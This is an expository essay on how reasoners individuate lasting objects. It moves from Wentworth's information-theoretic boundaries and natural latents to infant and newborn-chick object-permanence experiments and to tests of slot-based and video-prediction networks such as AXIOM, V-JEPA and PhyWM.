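His own proposal uses information. Let X be the variables inside a boundary and Y the variables far away from it. Noisy variables between them, such as the movements of air molecules, wipe out most of the information that passes through. Let f(X) be a summary of X that keeps everything relevant to Y. The boundary extends through time as well as space, so it may or may not follow the flower.

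Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the flower's outward shape and colour take 100 bits to describe and the arrangement of its cells takes 10,000. If the boundary moves with the flower, f(X) needs only about 100 bits, because nobody can tell from across the garden how the cells inside a stalk are arranged. If the boundary stays where it was while the flower bends away, cells that started inside it end up outside, in nearly the same arrangement. The early arrangement is then good evidence about something far away, so f(X) needs about 10,100 bits.

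Wentworth therefore defines an object's boundary as a local minimum of f(X), which means that any small change to the boundary would make f(X) larger. This deals with the cases in the table, at least informally. A flower remains the same flower when its molecules are replaced, because their arrangement survives. A similar flower nearby is a different object because its veins are different. The enlarged specimen still has the arrangement of the original, which is why biologists find it worth examining. The reasoner doesn't have to know what the arrangement is, only to believe that the flower has one and that it stays much the same from day to day.

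The proposal also partly answers the question about the ball behind the screen. An ordinary duplicate would have different grain and scratches, so the boundary with the smallest summary would follow the first ball into the assistant's hand. But if the duplicate had matched the ball molecule for molecule from the start, something far away would always have contained all of the ball's detail. Every boundary would then need that detail in f(X), so the method would not favour the original.

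People who commented on the post asked what else would count as an object. Wentworth accepts that a petal does, because a boundary around just the petal is also a local minimum. He denies that the north half of a flower or a particular cubic metre of air is an object. If somebody points at some air and five minutes later asks where it is, we could look in the same place, find the same molecules or follow the wind, and none of these is clearly right.

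He is convincing about air, which soon loses its arrangement, but less so about the half-flower, because its cells also stay together. If a user first drew the boundary around the north half, the smallest summary would come from following those cells. To exclude the half-flower, we have to compare that boundary with others the user might have drawn at the start. The method seems better at following something once somebody has marked it than at choosing what to mark. Orseau and Ring's theory of agents similarly needs somebody to draw the agent's boundary once, at the start.

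### Certainty and strange boundaries

One difficulty Wentworth discusses is that the summary contains information only if something is uncertain. In a deterministic world, a reasoner that knew the position of every molecule would have nothing to learn about Y from X, and every boundary would be equally good. Appealing to the uncertainty of ordinary observers doesn't satisfy Wentworth, because he thinks even a being with exact knowledge should be able to use the notion of a flower.

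He suggests that f(X) should also cover what would happen far away after an intervention, such as moving a cell. This gives even an all-knowing reasoner something to summarise. But f(X) then depends on which interventions we consider, much as Garrabrant's tables depend on which possible worlds we include.

Information can also leak out by unexpected routes. Microwaves passing through the flower might carry details of its structure across the garden. Wentworth replies that "near" and "far" are labels for sets of variables, so we can count the microwaves as near. He expects that noise will usually destroy the information they carry once they hit something else. His reply is reasonable, but it means that physical distance alone no longer determines which variables count as far.

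Finally, a boundary that follows every particle that ever touches the flower might make f(X) even smaller. Wentworth's remedy is to minimise the size of f(X) plus the complexity of the boundary. But complexity depends on the language of description, just as the length of a program in Solomonoff's theory depends on the machine. The penalty would be small in a language with a short word for this boundary.

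Wentworth hadn't tested the idea on a simulated flower, which would have taken a lot of computing. He proposed starting with a wave, which is made up of different particles as it moves, just as a glider is made up of different cells. Beck and Ramstead's burning fuse is a test of this sort, but it tests their method rather than his.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell later turned from boundaries to summaries. A latent is a variable that a reasoner doesn't observe but uses to explain what she does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions with respect to some parts of the world:

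- Mediation: once we know the latent, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from any one part alone.

An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates this with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of the green ones, and he adds random purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the drawings because we can recover them from either one, and once we know them, the rest of Alice's drawing doesn't help us predict the rest of Bob's. The post also mentions a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that we can recover the latent after leaving out any one part. When there are only two parts, this is the same as the stronger form.

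Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias three times and treat each flip as a part. The flips are independent once we know the bias, but we can't work out the bias from one flip. No other variable works either, because anything we can work out from the first flip alone is either that flip itself, in some form, or something we already knew. We can't recover the first flip from the other two, and knowing it doesn't make them independent of each other.

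If we flip the coin 1,000 times and treat each half of the sequence as a part, the bias becomes an approximate natural latent, because we can estimate it from either set of 500 flips to within about four percentage points. Whether there is a natural latent therefore depends on what we count as one part. The experimenter with the copper wire had a similar problem in deciding what to count as one instance.

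Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, again called Alice and Bob. They give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, but they may explain those observations with different latents. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whichever latent Bob uses. The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

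1. Suppose her latent is natural. She can work out its value from either part alone, so the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain the information too.
2. Now suppose she has the guarantee. Bob is free to use the whole first part as his latent, since the parts are trivially independent once we know one of them completely. Alice's latent must therefore follow from the first part alone. By the same reasoning it must follow from the second part alone. So it satisfies redundancy and is natural.

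The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts out treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The two majorities will differ only about 1.8% of the time, nearly always because the coin is close to fair. If she knows one batch, her average uncertainty about the majority in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit if she knew nothing about it. The theorem behind step 1 then implies that someone who knew only the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The majority isn't a natural latent, because the batches are still related once we know it. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time in one batch will do so in the other.

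### What the theorem leaves out

Suppose balls of various colours roll along the track, all at the same speed and starting at the same moment. One part of the film shows the ball before it reaches the screen, and the other shows it afterwards. Alice thinks there is one ball, and Bob thinks the assistant swaps it for a duplicate about half the time, but both predict the same films. The colour is a natural latent because we can see it in either part and, once we know it, the only thing left uncertain in each part is camera noise, which we can take to be independent between the two. So Bob's explanation must contain Alice's notion of the colour in some form.

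Whether the same ball came out isn't a natural latent, because neither part of the film is enough to determine it, so Alice has no guarantee that Bob can translate her claim about it. The theorem covers the features that a lasting ball explains, but not its being the same ball. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are also mostly quantities, such as the temperature of a gas. They expect that if some component of a system's state stays the same while everything else gets scrambled, that component will be a natural latent between early and late states, but this gives us only a lasting quantity, not a lasting object.

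Wentworth and Lorell state that Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Changing the variables can change the result, as it did with the three rooms. Suppose Carol keeps the record of her first batch but replaces the second with a record of whether each flip matched the corresponding flip in the first. Together the two records contain the same information as before. But a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands tails 70% of the time both give matches 58% of the time. She can no longer tell from the second record alone which way the coin leans, so its bias is no longer a natural latent between the two records.

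*Natural Latents*, the earlier post, contains a partial answer. In many physical systems, different choices of parts lead to nearly the same latent. One example is a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. If this tendency is weak, magnets that are far apart are independent, and there is nothing to summarise. If it is strong, most of the grid points in one direction, and we can find that direction from any large enough patch. It hardly matters which patches we choose if they are far apart, but they have to be patches of the grid rather than, say, arbitrary combinations of magnets from all over it. So the theory assumes that we know which things are near each other.

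The post's account of dogs assumes more. A particular dog may have three legs, so the account takes large random sets of dogs as the parts and the general properties of dogs as the latent. To form those sets, someone must already have told the dogs apart from one another and from the cats. The post acknowledges this circularity and relies on clustering, or grouping things by similarity, to remove it. Clustering could explain how a reasoner acquires the kind "dog", but only if the reasoner already has separate things to group.

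### Three foundations and a gap

In his November 2025 post *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems a natural thing to single out and its left half doesn't. He sorts the possible answers into three kinds. The first appeals to translation, because agents do well to use concepts that other agents share and that they can still use after learning more. The 2025 theorem is an answer of this kind, and it bears on de Blanc's agents, whose goals may stop making sense when they adopt a better theory.

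The second kind appeals to the structure of the environment. In a gas, small measurement errors soon grow until only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are useful for prediction. This is true for any agent that observes the gas. Wentworth connects this with his earlier result that information passing through many stages disappears unless nearly every stage preserves it almost perfectly.

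The third kind of argument appeals to the structure of minds. If most possible neural networks that do a task well had the same internal divisions, different training methods would tend to produce those divisions. Wentworth says this may not be true. He would like all three kinds of argument to lead to the same concepts.

A commenter on the post points out that the second kind still lacks an account of what it means for an object to persist, or for two things to be instances of the same object. The commenter suggests comparing the predictions we make about an object across its Markov blanket when we imagine moving it to another place or time. This would combine the two programmes, but like Beck and Ramstead's types, it would probably show only that two things are alike, not that they are the same thing. The flower proposal handles ordinary duplicates better because it uses hidden detail,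 but nobody has turned it into a theorem.

Another objection concerns the evidence that different minds share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that children learn words from a few examples, that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and that different networks develop similar internal representations. The first point is strong evidence that people share concepts, but the other two may show less about the world than they seem to. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a sympathetic introduction to this work, says that latents belong to a particular environment, and that language models have mostly observed text written by people. So a model that shares our concepts may, as Mitchell noted, have learned them from people rather than from the world.

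In the same introduction, the author expects that visitors from another planet who arrived without our concepts would acquire some of them by looking around, if their senses picked up some of what ours do. This condition matters because the 2025 theorem applies only to agents that make the same predictions about the same observations, and a creature the size of a bacterium shares almost no observations with us. In *How To Build A Brain*, a white paper for the company Noumenal Labs, Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in favour of building objects into machines. They argue that a single cell has to model the molecules around it, whereas people evolved among rocks and other large objects, so a machine that is to think as we do should start with models of such objects. As with the medical databases that use BFO, this shows only that a machine working with people needs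 the same objects they do.

Jakovac and Telcs (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, begin with the possible states of the whole universe and define an object class as a set of states that differ only in details irrelevant to the agent's purpose. The class for "book" contains every state in which the book exists, regardless of where Mars is. They don't derive these classes from statistics, because the agent's purpose determines which details to ignore. A class of this kind also doesn't provide a way of counting by itself. A state with one pen and a state with two both belong to the class of states in which there is a pen, so knowing that the world is in that class, like knowing that it is raining, doesn't require counting anything.

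## Do learners start with objects? Infants, chicks and neural networks, 1983 to 2026

Hume and Quine both described how a child might come to believe in lasting objects, but neither tested any children. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested infants and newborn chicks, and more recently computer scientists have given similar tests to neural networks. Tests on infants and chicks can show what some learners start with, which is the psychological question. The networks bear on the practical question, because designers can build a notion of objects into one network, leave it out of another and compare the results.

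### Infants and screens

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long an infant looks at an event. An infant who sees the same event over and over loses interest and looks away sooner. The experimenter then shows two new events. If the infant looks longer at one of them, many researchers conclude that the infant found it more surprising.

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that stuck out above and below a block hiding its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them, both of which were consistent with what the infants had seen. If the visible ends had moved from side to side together, the infants looked longer at the two short rods, as though they had expected a single one. If the rod had stayed still, they had no preference.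 *The development of contour processing* describes the same pattern in several studies of three- and four-month-olds, and notes that infants become sensitive to motion at about that age. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at the whole rod. Newborns may have no notion of an object with a hidden part, or they may just not see the movement well enough to use it.

Renée Baillargeon's 1987 experiment tested how infants respond when an object is completely hidden. Infants of three and a half and four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once they had lost interest, the experimenter put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after about 112 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the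 box were no longer there. The older infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. Among the younger infants, only those who had lost interest quickly looked longer at the impossible event.

In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey studied how infants of ten and twelve months count objects. A toy came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a different kind of toy did the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that there were two toys. When the screen dropped to reveal only one, the twelve-month-olds looked longer than their usual preferences would predict, but the ten-month-olds didn't. The ten-month-olds did expect two toys if they had first seen both at once. They could evidently tell toys apart by their places, but not by a change in kind alone. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* draws a related distinction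 between representing that there are two things and representing that there is a yellow ball and a pink bear. Infants have trouble keeping an object's features in mind while it is out of sight.

If this reading of the experiments is right, infants divide the world into countable things before they can say much, which is earlier than Quine supposed. Spelke also argued that infants have innate principles about objects. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* lists four that she and her colleagues proposed: objects move on continuous paths, they don't pass through one another, they fall if unsupported, and they don't change their motion abruptly. It objects that the last two describe how objects behave rather than what an object is, and that people and animals routinely break the last one. It also says that infants are not born with the ability to keep a hidden object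 in mind, but acquire it at around five months.

The experiments don't show that anything is innate. By three and a half months an infant has been awake for about a thousand hours, and has seen many things go behind others and come back.

### Other reasons to look longer

Some critics doubt that the infants expected anything about hidden objects. Infants like movement, so they may have looked longer at the screen that swung through 180 degrees because it moved more than the one that stopped at 112. Baillargeon had anticipated this objection, and found that infants looked about equally at the two movements when there was no box in the way. Another objection is that infants who aren't yet fully bored may prefer what is familiar. The full swing was the familiar movement, and adding a box might have revived that preference.

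Other measures give conflicting results. Infants younger than eight or nine months generally don't search for a hidden toy, which led the psychologist Jean Piaget to conclude that they don't expect it to still exist. Researchers using simpler reaching tasks have since found signs of this expectation in younger infants. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Eighteen-month-olds reacted when a hidden object wasn't where it should have been. Ten-month-olds didn't, although studies with a similar design had found that infants looked longer. The older group's result shows that the method can work, but pupils may be a less sensitive measure at ten months. There is therefore good evidence that infants respond to these displays as if objects persist, but much weaker evidence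 that they represent hidden objects from the start.

### Chicks in a virtual world

Nobody can control everything that an infant sees from birth, but with chicks this is nearly possible. As *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* points out, they can walk on the day they hatch and can grow up without a parent. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eggs in the dark and carried each chick to its own chamber, wearing night-vision goggles to find the way. Two of the chamber's walls were computer monitors, and there were no solid objects inside. Even the food was grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. (A chick could presumably still see its own feet.)

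Chicks become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. For four days, eight chicks saw a single red object moving around a virtual room that contained nothing it could go behind. From the fifth day, in each trial, two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen. In a harder version, one screen slid in front of the object and then back to its place, taking the object with it. Seven of the eight chicks still favoured the correct screen.

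Wood and colleagues then raised eight more chicks. Four lived in a natural world, where the object always reappeared from behind the screen that had hidden it. The other four lived in an unnatural world, where it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen. Each chick saw thousands of these events. In the tests, all eight spent more of the first minute beside the screen that the object had gone behind. Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks develop object permanence before they hatch, and that contrary evidence doesn't easily change it.

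The chicks may have followed a simpler rule, such as going to the place where they last saw the object. This fits every result except the trials with the sliding screen, and "go to whatever covered it" fits those as well. Neither rule requires a chick to represent something it can't see. Either way, the chicks started with something that works in a world of lasting objects, and they kept it even where it failed.

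The unnatural world also shows why such experiments can't settle whether inference logically presupposes objects. If the object has reappeared from behind the opposite screen ten times out of ten, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that it will do so again. This is a good inference, and we can state it without supposing that anything travelled between the screens. A very simple program could make it, so the chicks' failure to do so shows something about chicks rather than about inference. Success wouldn't have settled the question either, because making the inference still requires counting events and telling the screens apart, and raising a bird differently couldn't remove those individuals.

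The chicks may even have learned their expectation before hatching, from activity in their own retinas. This activity spreads in waves before an animal is born or hatches. Wood and colleagues describe the waves as bounded units that hold together and move on connected paths, much as bodies do, and suggest that the developing brain trains itself on them. Experience after hatching also matters, since chicks that see objects jump from place to place develop weaker object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks each raised with one virtual object came to recognise objects with surfaces, but not line drawings of the same objects.

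Earlier studies had also found that five-day-old chicks search behind the correct screen. The result from the unnatural world has less support because it depends on four chicks, although each completed an average of 1,661 trials. There is some reason to want another laboratory to repeat the experiment. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a failed attempt to repeat a different finding of Wood's, that newborn chicks prefer slow movement.

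### Programs with slots

A programmer who wants a network to start with objects can give it slots. A slot is a part of the program's memory that describes one object, for example by its position, colour and shape. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program of this kind that learns to play simple video games:

1. It describes each pixel by its colour and position, and assigns it to the slot that explains it best. If no slot explains the pixel well enough, the program opens a new one.
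2. It sorts the slots into types by colour and shape, so that what it learns about one ball applies to others like it.
3. It explains movement with a collection of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all the slots share.
4. It learns when each motion occurs from such things as the distance to the nearest object and the player's last action.

AXIOM's designers compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two leading programs that learn from pixels without slots. Each program had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives the average total reward in five of them.

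| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

Across the ten games, AXIOM had the highest average in six, tied with the better of its rivals in two, and came last in Drive and Cross. It is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

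This is some evidence that objects help a learner with little experience and little memory. But AXIOM's designers also supplied the games, in which a few shapes of a single colour move smoothly and occasionally meet, so a program with slots for coloured shapes starts with much of what it needs to play them. The designers accept that they built in these assumptions and AXIOM didn't discover them. The other programs seemed to have learned nothing in some games after 10,000 steps, but they improved in those games with more practice. So the experiment shows that slots save time in a world made of objects, but it doesn't show that a learner must have them.

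van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024), in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, make a stronger claim. They trained a program with slots to follow rules such as "if there is a heart, move the squares to the left, and otherwise move them to the right". They report that leading programs without object representations couldn't solve even this task. Their scenes were synthetic, and the failure of some programs without slots doesn't show that every such program would fail.

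Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, had already given a reason for doubt. They trained networks with and without slots on five sets of videos of interacting objects. The networks without slots often predicted the videos as well as those with slots, or better. They then changed one object in a scene and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the object from the change in the network's internal numbers. With enough training data, the classifier was right almost every time for simple scenes and about 70% of the time for complex ones. When they trained a network on separate frames instead of on predicting what happens next, the classifier did little better than chance.

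The codes for different objects still overlapped. For example, moving a red block might change one number by 1 and another by 3, while moving a blue block changes the first by 3 and the second by 1. We can tell which block moved by checking which number changed more, but both numbers change when either block moves. Saanum and colleagues suggest that this overlap helps a network to generalise, because it can represent a rotation similarly whichever object rotates.

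Brian Cantwell Smith's warning about inscription errors applies here, because the researchers told the classifier which object had changed in each training example. The classifier's success shows that the information is available to somebody who already tells the blocks apart, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it to keep track of blocks.

### From 98% to chance

Later researchers asked the same question about much larger networks that learn from ordinary video. One of these, Meta's V-JEPA, has no slots. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor fills in the numbers for parts of the video that the trainers have hidden.

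Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA much as Baillargeon tested infants. They showed it pairs of possible and impossible videos, such as one of a ball rolling behind a screen and coming out and one of the ball never reappearing. They measured "surprise" as the difference between the predictor's output for the later frames and the encoder's output from the actual frames. V-JEPA was right about a pair if this difference was larger for the impossible video. It was right for 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. Untrained networks scored close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got more than 70% on every property that IntPhys tests. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner doesn't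 need hardwired knowledge of objects to understand intuitive physics.

Four months later some of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of sight. They made the videos in sets of four, so that an ending that is possible in one setting is impossible in another. For example, a ball can continue straight down an empty path but not through a brick. The table gives the percentages of correct answers they reported, which for the networks are the best of several runs.

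| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, which also predicts video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4 |

The expectations that V-JEPA had seemed to acquire therefore didn't carry over to more realistic scenes. The networks may contain the right information without prediction error revealing it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used trained classifiers to try to read the answers to IntPhys 2 from the internal states of several networks. Accuracy was between about 55% and 68% for every network.

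The results on the easier tests are also less clear than they looked. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of input frames that gave the predictor its best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) fixes that number in advance and reports that the original V-JEPA scores 50.7% on GRASP, which is no better than guessing.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found a problem with using prediction error to measure surprise. Their videos showed a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole, then stopping at the level of the platform or continuing to fall. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole, so a network that has learned how solid objects behave should give larger errors for stopping than for falling when there is a hole, but not when there is a platform. V-JEPA 2 gave larger errors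 for stopping in both cases, so its error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible. Critics of looking-time studies suspect that the infants who watched the swinging screen also responded to the motion rather than to its impossibility.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues that if we average a network's error over a whole video, we can't tell whether the network is responding to the impossible event or to something else in the scene. It compares this with infant research, where pupil measurements over time revealed changes that a single average would have hidden.

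### The ball behind the screen, again

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, avoided averages by looking at what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden region. They made pairs of videos of a moving ball that are identical until the ball goes out of sight. The ball then keeps moving in one video and no longer exists in the other. They withheld the hidden region from the network, had it predict the missing numbers, and checked which video the prediction was closer to.

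Just after the ball disappeared, one version of V-JEPA 2 gave an answer closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was 0%. The same version did better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, averaging 41% of scenes, but copying the last view of the ball would have scored at least 97%. Larger and smaller versions did no better with either kind of ball.

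The network still had the information, since a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's numbers, in every scene, whether there was a ball. The predictor's answer also kept a faint trace of the ball, but it was too weak to change the result. The result depended partly on how much of the picture was hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the remaining picture as well, as V-JEPA's trainers do, one of the three versions kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

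Xie and Alanwar then tried new ways of training the predictor. One used ordinary video, often with part of the picture hidden from some moment until the end of the clip. The predictor now retained a moving ball for about a second after it went out of sight, but mostly placed it where it had disappeared, as if it had stopped there. In the twelve-pixel film, this predictor would place the ball behind the edge of the screen and never predict that it would come out.

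Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. After 3,000 training steps, the proportion of scenes in which the predictor kept the ball rose from 5% to 100%. They describe this as installing a prior. A learner can therefore acquire through training the sort of expectation that Spelke thought innate, and someone who examined the network only afterwards couldn't tell that the expectation had been learned. The same training raised the network's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without boxes also raised the score, so a higher score doesn't show that a network has learned to expect hidden things to persist.

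### Objects from imaginary pokes

*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, a 2026 paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, claimed that "rich object understanding emerges" from a network without slots. The network, PhyWM, predicts how the parts of a picture would move if something pushed one spot. A separate procedure finds the objects by trying several of these imaginary pushes, generating several possible outcomes and grouping the pixels that consistently move together. It needs more than one outcome because a push on a person's hand might move the hand alone or the whole body.

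PhyWM's outlines match the correct ones fairly well. On a set of pictures called SpelkeBench, the overlap averages 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. SAM2, a widely used program for outlining objects, scores 0.62, and an older network that predicts only one outcome per poke scores 0.33.

Four-month-olds also joined the ends of Kellman and Spelke's rod only when the ends moved together. But the infants did this unprompted, whereas PhyWM's designers defined an object as whatever moves together and wrote the procedure that finds it. The network predicts the movement, and its training used information from another program about how each part of the videos moved. Without that information, its score drops to 0.58. PhyWM also trains on pairs of frames at most a second apart, so the result concerns individuation and is little evidence of whether the network could find an object again after a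 long gap.

The correct answers in SpelkeBench come from people. Its makers started with pictures in which somebody had already marked out regions, removed the sky and the ground, and then went through the rest by hand to take out things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. A high score therefore means a program agrees with people about which things can be picked up or pushed.

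### Who chose the film

People also decide what these networks see. The person holding a camera points it at things, keeps them in the frame and follows them when they move. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* explains that a language model wrote the search queries for much of PhyWM's 7,000 hours of video, starting from lists of sports and other activities and adding product reviews. A program then discarded videos with too little movement and favoured those that matched words such as "action" and "motion". A network that learns about objects from such videos may, much like a language model, be learning partly from people who already divide the world into objects.

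The choice of training video makes a large difference. Garrido and colleagues trained versions of V-JEPA on separate collections, and tutorial videos, on subjects such as cooking, gave the best results. About 200,000 short clips of people acting on objects, such as uncovering or throwing them, gave results close to chance. Quantity doesn't explain the difference, since those clips run longer in total than the 128 hours of tutorials that were enough on their own.

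Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video that no camera operator had framed. It came from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The network scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other networks scored between 52% and 54%, including a version of V-JEPA 2 that had trained on more than 1.7 million hours by their count. This doesn't show that the earlier networks owed their success to camera operators, because none of the networks did well on this test. The children also influenced what their cameras recorded, since a six-month-old, already older than the infants who watched Baillargeon's screen, turns its head towards the things that interest it.

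A better test would use video from a camera that turns at random, and a task that some networks can do. Even then, a network's design would favour some divisions of the picture over others. V-JEPA has no built-in slots, but both it and PhyWM cut each frame into small squares, which gives them information about which pixels are neighbours. If we rearranged the pixels of every frame in the same way, no information would be lost, and Solomonoff's predictor would need only a somewhat longer program to put them back. But each small square would hold pixels from all over the picture, and V-JEPA would probably learn far more slowly, if it learned anything.
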